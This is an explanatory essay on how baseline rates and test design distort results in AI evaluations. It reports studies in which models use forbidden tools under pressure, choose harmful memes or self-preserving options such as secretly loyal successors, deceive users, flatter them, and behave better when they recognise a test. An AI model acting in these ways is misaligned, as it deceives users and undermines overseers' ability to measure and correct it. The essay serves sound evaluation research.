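The critics agreed that this would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also narrowed their claim, saying that if changing a few settings can raise the score as much as training does, it isn't clear that the training improved reasoning. The reader suggested that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, but that the conclusions had not been shown to be wrong. The critics agreed that this was a good summary.

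That summary seems right to me as a matter of logic, though a uniform 15 points is unlikely.

 The table of starting scores already counts against it, since the gap between the two setups ranges from 0.3 to 23 points across four untrained models. (The model with the smallest gap could hardly solve any problems in either setup.)

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested starting and trained models under the same setup. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, compared with 64.3% for the original. Reinforcement learning therefore improved this model's score by 12 to 15 points, about half of the 28.8 points that *Spurious Rewards* reports for training on correct answers, although these were different training runs.

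The gains were much less reliable for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. The OpenRS paper had reported improvements of 10 to 15% over it on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. Of the reinforcement-learning variants they re-ran, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests. Two others did somewhat better on AIME 2024, but most of that advantage disappeared on AIME 2025.

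The *Spurious Rewards* researchers answered the criticism with more experiments. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that their results hold across several prompts. It also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This gain required no training and was nearly as large as the 21.4 points they got from random rewards.

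Their paper offers a partial explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, and 35.0% of the answers without code. Most of the odd rewards made it write code more often. Just starting its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that such surprising reinforcement-learning results depend on how well the model and the task already match.

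Identical prompts, then, do not guarantee a fair test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature separately for each model. Whether to do this or give both models the same settings depends on the claim. If the claim is that training gave a model a new ability, both models should get their best settings, found with equal effort and without using the test questions. If the claim is that training changed how a model behaves for its users, both should get the prompt and settings that users will have.

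### Giving a pretrained model a format it can follow

Pretrained models are the hardest to test fairly because they are bad at conversation. A pretrained model given a maths question in a chat template may solve it and then continue into another question. Scoring software that reads the last number in the text will then mark a correct solution wrong. Including a few worked examples in the prompt usually helps, because they indicate what kind of document the model is continuing.

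Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the start of each answer and let the model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with two tokens (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay"), its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Reinforcement learning had also raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

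The opening "Okay" works because it begins 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late part of Olmo's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model. Starting answers with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. So a format that suits one pretrained model may not help another, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

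Openings also change safety results, where the effect is more worrying. On 200 unsafe requests, Olmo gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time when it began with the full stop, line breaks and "Okay", but 42.4% of the time when it began with "Okay" and a comma. A researcher could reach very different conclusions about safety training depending on which rate they used as the baseline. The best opening gives a better idea of the model's capabilities, but researchers should always report the run with no supplied opening beside any other, because it shows how the model usually behaves.

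### Are pretrained models sycophantic?

An older dispute about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, shows how hard it can be to agree on a pretrained baseline. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's models with questions in which a user describes herself, states an opinion and asks the assistant to choose between two answers. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, made little difference. Even a model with none was sycophantic, so on that evidence, assistant training could not be the main cause.

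The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this odd, because it isn't obvious why a model that only predicts text would predict such strong agreement from an unknown assistant. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post, nostalgebraist put Perez's questions about language research to OpenAI's pretrained models. Two of them, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time (chance is 50%). An OpenAI researcher added that the pretrained GPT-4 scored 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's post-trained models agreed about 90% of the time. These results suggest that post-training causes the strong agreement, at least in OpenAI's models.

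Readers of the post suggested several differences in measurement that might explain the conflict:

- Perez and colleagues had counted how often the sycophantic answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Switching to Perez's method barely changed the results.
- Perez's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is", and nostalgebraist's did not. Adding the phrase moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%.
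- Anthropic's model with no reinforcement learning might already have had some training as a polite assistant. nostalgebraist had asked Perez about this earlier, and the answer left the conflict unexplained.

Later results for pretrained models are mixed. Google's larger ones also score high on Perez's test. Post-training seems to increase some kinds of sycophancy, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning changed the rate on Perez's test by less than 5 points, while the rate on a test of flattering feedback rose from about 20% to 30%. The scales also differ, since a model with no sycophancy scores 50% on Perez's test and 0% on the feedback test. Attributing sycophancy to a fine-tuning run therefore requires the rate for the particular model it started from, rather than a figure for pretrained models in general.

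### The same answers under different judges

Scoring can create an effect even if both models get perfect prompts. Gupta and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment by rescoring the same model answers, changing the judge model and whether an answer exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

If a researcher scored the reference model last year with one judge and the trained model this year with another, a difference of 9 points could come entirely from the judges. The judge can change by accident, because a company may update a model without changing its name. The judges can also differ when someone compares a new result with a published baseline. If a judge tends to give round scores, many answers may score exactly 30, so whether the threshold includes 30 matters more than one would expect.

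The result also depends on how researchers read the judge's score. They can take the single score it outputs, or they can average all possible scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The wording of the judge's instructions may bias the result too. Gupta and colleagues note that many studies of emergent misalignment use leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful".

Even when one judge scores both models, it can treat them differently. As the fantasy-fiction example showed, a judge may mistake an unusual style for misalignment, and only the trained model has that style. People therefore need to read a sample of answers from each model and compare their verdicts with the judge's. A high published agreement rate does not replace this check. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, reported 97.1% agreement with humans, yet Gupta and colleagues found that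 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide what was true.

### When a bug weakens the comparison method

When a paper compares a new training method with an established one, the reference model is also trained, and its training can go wrong. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that this had happened across a line of research.

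The established method first trains a model on worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then uses reinforcement learning. Several newer methods mix the two, and their developers reported better results. Many of these comparisons relied on supervised fine-tuning runs affected by two software bugs. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into pieces and adds up what the model should learn from them. A bug introduced in September 2024 in DeepSpeed, a widely used package, caused all but the first piece to be ignored under certain settings. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF package, gave every piece equal weight regardless of how many words it contained.

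Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average score on six tests was 48.3% with both bugs, 49.1% with only the second fixed, 53.4% with only the first fixed, and 54.0% with both fixed. Training with a separate package gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the repaired version worked. The newer methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug weakened only the baseline they were compared with.

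One team's baseline was weak for a different reason. The team had trained it with a larger batch and a learning rate ten times lower than the others. With better settings for the baseline, the new method's lead over supervised fine-tuning fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

After the corrections, the established method averaged 57.0% on six maths tests, compared with 53.2% for the best of the newer methods. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, at 43.7% against 21.5%. One newer method still did better on tests of science and general knowledge, scoring 62.5% against 59.9%. Most of the newer methods' scores came from the original papers, so this comparison wasn't perfectly matched either. But when Limozin and colleagues re-ran one of those methods, LUFFY, it averaged 46.3%, below its published 50.1%, so using published scores probably didn't favour the established method.

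Earlier researchers reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full system prompt, so they gave it a simpler one. After fine-tuning without the bugs, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty. The simpler prompt had hidden the earlier failure, which was a symptom of the broken training.

### A procedure for the baseline run

The following order catches the cheap mistakes before the expensive runs begin.

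1. **State the claim.** Decide whether it concerns what the model can do or what it tends to do for users. This determines whether each model gets its own best settings or both get the same realistic ones.
2. **Fix the reference model.** Record the exact checkpoint, or the dated version if the model is closed, along with its chat template and default system prompt.
3. **Reproduce a published score.** Run the reference model on a standard test with the settings that the publisher used. If the result differs by more than sampling error can explain, find out why before going further. A team that got 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 would have had a reason to stop here. For a behaviour that nobody has measured in this model, an ordinary maths or knowledge test can still expose a wrong template or damaged weights.
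4. **Read the raw answers.** Look at several dozen from the reference model. Count how many hit the token limit, refuse, make no sense or contain an answer that the software missed.
5. **Choose the format on separate questions.** Try several prompts, and worked examples if the model is pretrained. Give the trained model the same number of tries.
6. **Freeze the settings and run both models.** Use the same software and hardware for both, and generate the reference answers afresh even if old ones exist.
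7. **Score all the answers together.** Mix the two models' answers, hide which model wrote each one, and use one version of the judge with one threshold rule. Have people check a sample from each model.
8. **Vary the doubtful settings.** Change the prompt, the temperature and the threshold one at a time, for both models, and report how far the difference moves.
9. **Save everything.** Publish the answers, the prompts, the judge's instructions and, where possible, the trained weights. With the weights, anyone who doubts the baseline can put both models through the same test.

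If the comparison is with another training method, step 3 also applies to the training. This means training the comparison model with a second, independent software package and checking that the scores agree, as Limozin and colleagues did.

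## Why the untrained model's rate changes from one test set to another

Two research teams might follow this procedure with equal care, test the same reference model on different prompts, and find different rates of misbehavior, such as 13% and 37%. Both rates can be correct, because a baseline rate depends on the test set as well as the model.

### The rate as a weighted sum

To see why, sort the prompts in a test set into types. Let w<sub>k</sub> be the share of prompts that belong to type k, and p<sub>k</sub> the rate at which the model misbehaves on that type. The overall rate is

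r = Σ w<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>,

where Σ means adding up the products for all the types. The shares add up to 1. Whoever builds the test set decides the shares, while each p<sub>k</sub> also depends on the model.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of easy prompts and on 40% of hard ones, which tempt it more.

| Test set | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% | 13% |
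| 10% easy, 90% hard | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% | 37% |

The model is identical in both rows. If a researcher took the baseline from the first set and tested the fine-tuned model on the second, fine-tuning that changed nothing would appear to raise the rate by 24 percentage points.

A type can be as narrow as a single question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, and a judge model scored each answer for harmlessness from 0 to 100. The average was 98 on a question about a dinner party and 68 on one from a user who has had enough of her husband. These are average scores, not rates, but they show how much a model's behaviour can vary within a set of only eight questions.

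### How strongly the prompt invites the behaviour

Some prompts give a model more reason to misbehave than others. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two versions of one task. Each model played an investor in a simulated online market, where it chose memes to post and earned points for their popularity. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented an invented claim about a public figure as fact. In the survival version, the model could stay in the market only by reaching a financial target.

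All ten models chose harmful memes more often in the survival version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61% with no training between the two measurements. (Those percentages match 9 and 14 choices out of 23, so the figures for single models are probably rough.) A researcher who fine-tuned GPT-5.1 and then tested it only in the survival version would need 61% as the baseline. If they used 39% instead, fine-tuning would appear to raise the rate by 22 points even if it had no effect.

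Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, put more direct pressure on the model. They gave it a task and two tools, one safe and one forbidden, and told it that either would work. The safe tool always returned an error. Messages about deadlines or money, for example, then urged the model to finish, through up to twelve levels of increasing pressure. Models used the forbidden tool much more often under pressure than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate under pressure reached 79%.

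Part of such a rise may come from the model having more chances to use the forbidden tool. A run ends when the model uses it, so the share of runs that have ended this way cannot fall as the messages continue. A model with a constant 5% chance of using the tool at each of twelve levels would use it in 46% of runs, even if the growing pressure had no effect. Because the number of turns affects the rate, it is part of the test set too.

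Human intuition is unreliable for judging which of two test sets is harder for a model. *GAIN* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a workplace rule conflicts with a goal, and the person or model taking the test can follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to someone else. Offering people a personal benefit nearly doubled the rate at which they broke the rule, from 10.9% to 20.1%. Language models broke the rule less often when offered a personal benefit than when under no pressure, even Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which were more inclined to break rules to begin with.

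Post-training may have taught models to turn down obvious invitations to be selfish, as *GAIN* suggests. That could be consistent with the meme experiment, where Sakib and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the threat of elimination rather than the reward. A researcher who assumed that a selfish incentive always raises the baseline would have got the direction wrong for these models, so the reference model has to be run on both tests.

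### Two question sets, four models

An experiment on pretraining shows how the choice of questions affects both the baseline and the apparent effect of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI influences how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The unfiltered model learned from 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. The filtered model's data excluded documents that a blocklist had flagged for discussing AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus invented material, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented material described AI systems that choose misaligned actions, and the other's described AI systems that choose aligned ones.

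Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions, 2,671 based on blog posts, podcasts and similar sources (the "article-sourced" questions) and 1,503 based on a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

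| Model | Misaligned choices, article-sourced | Misaligned choices, textbook-sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| With alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

For each article-sourced question, the researchers had generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses one way or the other. They generated none for the textbook-sourced questions, which therefore tested whether a lesson learned from the documents carried over to new situations.

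The misalignment documents raised the rate by 6 points on the matching, article-sourced questions and had no effect on the textbook-sourced ones. A researcher using only the first set would conclude that reading about bad AI makes a model somewhat worse, while one using only the second would conclude that it makes no difference. The alignment documents lowered the rate by 36 points on one set and 34 on the other, so their effect carried over almost completely.

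The match can't explain why the unfiltered model's baseline differs between the sets, because that model never saw the invented documents. The difference probably doesn't come from web discussions that resembled the article-sourced questions either, because filtering out text about AI would then have narrowed the gap, and the gap grew from 5 points to 9. The article-sourced questions may simply contain more tempting or confusing choices. The 5-point gap is also fairly small, given a standard error of about 2 points on each rate.

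Different models can have quite different rates on the same questions. OpenAI used both test sets in its experiment on stories of good and bad AI, and all three of its models scored much higher for alignment than those of Tice and colleagues. OpenAI's models were more capable and reasoned before answering.

### What a guesser would score

A two-option question has a built-in rate of 50% for a model that guesses. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, which makes it hard to interpret. If a model guesses on a share g of the questions and chooses the misaligned option at rate m on the rest, then

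r = g × 50% + (1 − g) × m.

A rate of 45% could come from a model that never guesses and has m = 45%. It could also come from a model that doesn't understand 80% of the questions, guesses on those, and picks the misaligned option on 25% of the rest, since 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%.

The rise from 45% to 51% with the misalignment documents might mean that the model had learned to misbehave, or just that it had become more confused. Tice and colleagues also found that adding such documents later in training raised the rate further, which suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation.

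All four models practised on multiple-choice questions during training, and every test question appeared with its options in both orders. Reversing the order prevents a habit of choosing the first option from counting as a preference, but a model with that habit still scores exactly 50%. Reporting how often a model chooses the same action in both orders would help. A model guessing at random would do so half the time.

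On open questions, a model that produces nonsense has a misalignment rate near 0% because the coherence filter removes its answers. The same model could look safe on that test and have a rate of about 50% on another.

Filtering answers also makes the rate depend on the test set. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 open questions and excludes incoherent answers, clear refusals and unrelated computer code before calculating the rate. Suppose a model gives five misaligned answers out of 100 on each of two question sets, but refuses 60 times on the second and never on the first. Its rate is 5% on the first set and 12.5% on the second, because only 40 of the second set's answers are counted.

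Even the format of an open answer can matter. Zhang and colleagues asked each of the eight questions in three ways: plainly, with a request for an answer in JSON (a format for structured data), and with a template for the model to fill in. Averaging their harmlessness scores over the eight questions gives:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Plain | JSON | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 87.6 | 87.9 | 97.9 |
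| Instruction-tuned | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 90.5 | 97.5 | 90.6 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code started from the instruction-tuned model and lowered its score by about 9 points in the plain and template formats and by 2 in JSON. Compared with the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model looks safer in plain text and JSON but more harmful in the template. Someone who mistakenly used the pretrained model as the baseline could therefore have concluded that fine-tuning made the model safer or more harmful, depending on the format.

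### Roles and earlier safety training

A system prompt can change the baseline even when the questions stay the same. Tice and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour reduced misaligned choices further after post-training. Giving the model a different role can also change the rate. Sakib and colleagues switched three models from investing for themselves to advising a client on which memes to post, and harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 points. Claude models have also shown more misalignment when a prompt gave them another name.

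The baseline also depends on how well the model's safety training covers the situations in the test. The post-training by Tice and colleagues included about 150,000 safety examples, mostly about misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous requests, but their test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Even with the helpful system prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on article-sourced questions. The model trained on alignment documents became slightly worse after post-training, and the researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data.

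A small change in wording can make a test less familiar to a model. Sehwag and colleagues gave some of their forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. For example, they renamed a tool for forcing greater access privileges as one for enabling direct access to logs. The tool's function and the explicit warning about its consequences stayed the same. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tools in 15.8% of cases when they had harmful-sounding names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones.

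Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety behaviour relies more on alarming words than on an understanding of consequences. This seems the most likely explanation, since the warning was there both times. For anyone choosing a test set, it means a label can almost quadruple the baseline.

### Signs that the scenario is a test

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment fell to 0%. Researchers then weakened the model's internal activity associated with recognising evaluations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This may have changed other things too, so 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate, but 0% was probably too low.

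Recognising a test is usually easy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of these judgements.

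Being able to spot a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Explicit mentions of being evaluated appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% for real conversations. OpenAI accepts that this kind of awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

That influence is hard to measure because awareness of being tested also varies from one test to another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 deceived less often in samples where it mentioned being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes this pattern to differences between the test environments, and reports no consistent link between mentioning a test and deceiving within single environments.

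Because the pooled rate is a weighted sum, awareness of being tested can appear to reduce deception even when it has no effect in any environment. Suppose there are two environments with 100 samples each. In the first, the model mentions being tested in 80 samples and deceives in 5% of cases whether or not it mentions this. In the second, it mentions being tested in 10 samples and deceives in 30% of cases either way. The pooled deception rate is about 8% for samples that mention a test and 25% for the others, because most of the samples that mention a test come from the environment where deception is rare.

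A model may also know a scenario from its training data. Tice and colleagues created this familiarity deliberately with their article-sourced questions, and it could raise or lower the rate depending on what the AI in the documents did. Published test scenarios can also enter training data by accident, along with people's discussions of how models responded. A baseline measured on such a scenario may reflect what the model has read about that particular test.

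### Eight questions or 48

How researchers select questions can affect the rate as much as the content of the questions. The clearest case is the original study of emergent misalignment, which found a rate of about 20% on its eight showcase questions and 6% on its 48 pre-registered ones. Pooling all 56 with equal weight would have given 8%.

Choosing questions because they bring out interesting answers gives all the weight to types with a high p<sub>k</sub>. It also favours questions that drew bad answers partly by luck, which tend to give lower rates when someone repeats the test. The original GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the eight questions, so the selection raised the fine-tuned model's rate and left the original's near zero.

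One critic argued in an online discussion that the high headline rates all depended on hand-picked questions or on answer formats that resembled the coding data. The critic noted that on the pre-registered questions, the model trained on insecure code had a rate of 5.7%, barely different from the 5.2% for a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. On this view, the study gave only weak evidence that misalignment spreads from code to ordinary conversation.

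The comparison with that second copy is a fair reason to doubt that insecure code is unusually damaging. It can't show that insecure code had no effect, because the second copy had also been through harmful fine-tuning. Testing for an effect requires a comparison with the original GPT-4o's rate on the same 48 questions.

Defenders of the research rely on the distinction Betley and colleagues drew for their referee between proving that misalignment exists and measuring how large it is. They say even a single question, such as one about gender roles, can prove it exists if the misaligned answers are clear and unrelated to code. Measuring its size takes more than better questions, because nobody has settled whether a model that often gives crude, barely coherent malicious answers is more misaligned than one that rarely gives clever ones.

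Readers can only apply that distinction if researchers report the rate for each question. An average of 10% over eight questions could come from a 10% rate on every question, or from 80% on one and 0% on the other seven. In the second case, the model is misaligned on one subject, but readers who see only the average may assume the problem is much broader.

The unfinished sentences that Schreiber and Goldstein used avoid the selection problem. There are 240 of them, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, violence and self-preservation, and their wording does not suggest a harmful ending. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 points on this set, by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by 23.1 points on a deception test. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the eight showcase questions, but its size still varies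 with the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose to weight the categories equally, which balances the set but doesn't make it resemble what users ask.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, with various learning-rate schedules. The average harmlessness score was 68 on 200 common user questions, 48 on the showcase questions in their three formats, and 22 on a benchmark of harmful prompts. A reader who saw only one of these averages could think the models were mostly harmless or mostly dangerous, depending on the test set.

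### Conversations chosen because they elicit deception

Real conversations, not just artificial questions, can give a misleading baseline if researchers select them for the behaviour being tested. OpenAI selected conversations this way for its production deception test, one of the chat tests in its experiment on alignment documents. It searched ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, for points at which models reliably deceive the user. To test a new model, OpenAI keeps the conversation up to that point, has the new model write the next reply, and uses another model to check the new model's reasoning for deception.

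A test set selected for conversations where deception is likely gives the rate of deception in those conversations, which can be far from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are of this kind, and a model deceives in 40% of them and in 0.01% of the rest. That makes about 300 deceptive replies in a million, or 0.03%. The selected set would give a baseline of 40%, more than a thousand times higher, even though every conversation in it is real.

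OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports figures for another behaviour, harassment, on two sets of conversations. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases where its existing models did badly, and 17.8% of GPT-5.5's outputs in the harassment category broke the rules there. For conversations representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break them, a rate roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and calls its method for estimating the ordinary rate experimental.

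When a test set mixes easy and hard prompts, a researcher who knows how common each type is in real use can correct the rate by weighting each type by its share. That correction is much harder here because OpenAI chose the conversations by their outcome, so they don't form a natural type whose share of traffic anyone can easily count.

Selecting conversations by outcome also makes it harder to compare models. If researchers collect conversations because an older model failed in them, that model will almost certainly have a high baseline on the set. A newer model may do better on it because it is safer, or because its failures occur in different conversations. Sets selected for deception also tend to have high base rates, which affect how large a change can appear.

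Williams and colleagues tested how well sets of difficult conversations predict what happens after release. They compared OpenAI's difficult conversations with a uniform sample of recent traffic, in which they replaced only the final reply with one from the new model. For the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the difficult conversations in 7, about as many as random guessing would.

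Uniform samples also have weaknesses. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. This seems to be mostly because their simulation did not reproduce the real software closely enough. People's use of ChatGPT also changes over time, so even a representative baseline applies only to the traffic it was measured on.

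The main reason to keep using selected conversations is that they can make rare behaviour measurable. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a uniform sample of a million, so a training method that halved its frequency would show no measurable effect. On a set selected to provoke that failure, a few hundred conversations might be enough to detect the change.

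## How the baseline rate changes the reported size of an effect

Running the right reference model and the trained model on the same prompts gives two rates for each test set. Most papers reduce these to one number, such as "a drop of 30 points" or "half as much deception". There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two effects appears larger, because each method uses the baseline differently.

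### Four measures of a change

Write r for the baseline rate and r′ for the rate after training, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 100 × (r′ − r) | Out of every 100 answers, how many more show the behaviour? |
| Relative change | (r′ − r) ÷ r | How big is the change compared with the amount of the behaviour there was before? |
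| Odds ratio | [r′ ÷ (1 − r′)] ÷ [r ÷ (1 − r)] | By what factor did the odds of the behaviour change? |
| Headroom-normalised shift | (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r) | How much of the possible rise happened? |

The odds are the number of answers that show the behaviour for each one that doesn't, so a rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means the odds fell. Headroom is the distance between the baseline and 100%.

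The odds ratio gives the same size of effect whether a researcher counts good answers or bad ones. Switching from one to the other turns an odds ratio of 0.5 into 2, which is an equally large effect in the other direction. The relative change can differ greatly depending on which answers are counted. When bad answers fall from 4% to 2%, their rate halves, but the rate of good answers rises from 96% to 98%, an increase of only about 2%.

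### One halving, two test sets

Suppose an intervention halves a model's rate of deception on each of two test sets, one that often elicits deception and one that rarely does.

| | Tempting set | Mild set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 60% | 4% |
| Rate after the intervention | 30% | 2% |
| Difference | −30 points | −2 points |
| Relative change | −50% | −50% |
| Odds ratio | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Headroom-normalised shift | −0.75 | −0.02 |

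The intervention lowered the rate by 15 times as many percentage points on the tempting set as on the mild set, but it halved the rate on both. The odds ratio also makes the effect look larger on the tempting set, at 0.29 against 0.49. Reading 0.29 as "the rate fell by 71%" would be wrong, because the rate fell by half. The same misreading matters little on the mild set, where the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, 0.50. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis* puts the limit for this close agreement at rates of about 10%.

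These numbers are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A company that wants to know how many fewer deceptive replies its users will get needs the difference in percentage points, measured on prompts like those its users send. A researcher who suspects that the intervention blocks half of all deceptive replies on any test set needs the relative change. The choice also determines which of two results reported for Claude models is larger. The drop from 65% to 19% is larger in percentage points, but the drop from 22% to 3% is larger in relative terms.

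### Floors and ceilings

The baseline rate on the mild set is 4%, so even a perfect intervention could lower it by only 4 points. The same 4-point drop would be a minor improvement on the tempting set. This is a floor effect, meaning that the baseline is so close to 0% that a decrease is hard to detect. If a safety method appears to have no effect on such a set, the method may not work, or there may have been too little unsafe behavior for it to reduce.

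Harmful fine-tuning has the opposite limit. It can add up to 96 points on the mild set but only 40 on the tempting one, so a training run that adds 50 points on the mild set can't add as many on the tempting set. This ceiling effect can make a model that already behaves badly look resistant to harmful training.

Some of the formulas are undefined when the baseline is 0% or 100%. GPT-4o's rise from 0% to 20% after training on insecure code has no relative change or odds ratio, because both would require dividing by zero. The headroom-normalised shift is undefined at a baseline of 100%, which leaves no headroom to divide by. Baselines just above zero are almost as awkward, because a rise from 0.1% to 2% sounds alarming as a twentyfold increase but not as a rise of 1.9 percentage points.

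### Prompts that training doesn't affect

Most test sets contain some prompts on which fine-tuning makes no difference. A few already make the starting model misbehave every time, and others never make either model misbehave. Adding such prompts affects each measure differently. Suppose that the starting model misbehaves on 20 of 100 prompts and the trained model on 60, and that a researcher then adds 100 prompts of one kind or the other.

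| Test set | Rates | Difference | Relative change | Odds ratio | Headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 prompts | 20% → 60% | 40 points | +200% | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| With 100 that both models always fail | 60% → 80% | 20 points | +33% | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| With 100 that neither model ever fails | 10% → 30% | 20 points | +200% | 3.9 | 0.22 |

Training had the same effect in all three rows. Adding hopeless prompts leaves the headroom-normalised shift at 0.50, and adding harmless prompts leaves the relative change at +200%. The other two measures change in both cases.

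A dispute about a cancer-screening trial turned on the same arithmetic. Some participants probably had bowel cancer before the trial began, and critics recalculated the results after removing various assumed numbers of these cases. The ratio of the cancer rates in the two groups then ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, as *Choosing a sensible contrast makes "prevalence bias" irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* explains, so screening could look very effective or only mildly so. The survival ratio, which compares the shares of people who did *not* get cancer, was identical in every scenario. The headroom-normalised shift is 1 minus the survival ratio, so it would not have moved either. (The difference in points also stayed the same, presumably because bowel cancer was rare enough that removing a few cases hardly changed the size of the groups.)

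### EMERGE, a benchmark built on headroom

Domingues and colleagues chose the headroom-normalised shift for EMERGE, their benchmark of emergent misalignment, to compare how far different kinds of harmful fine-tuning push different models towards bad behaviour in general. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, separately on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets included insecure code, wrong answers about law, cars and finance, and replies that flatter the user.

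The 3,202 test prompts came from existing benchmarks, with about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, help with weapons of mass destruction, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Two judge models from different companies scored the answers against a separate description of each behaviour, using the same cut-offs as Betley and colleagues. The researchers then averaged the shifts calculated from the two judges' scores.

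The researchers kept refusals in the total for the first four behaviours, because refusing is the right answer when a user asks for something dangerous. They left refusals out for the other four because the judge compares those answers with a known fact or a correct response, and a refusal gives it nothing to compare.

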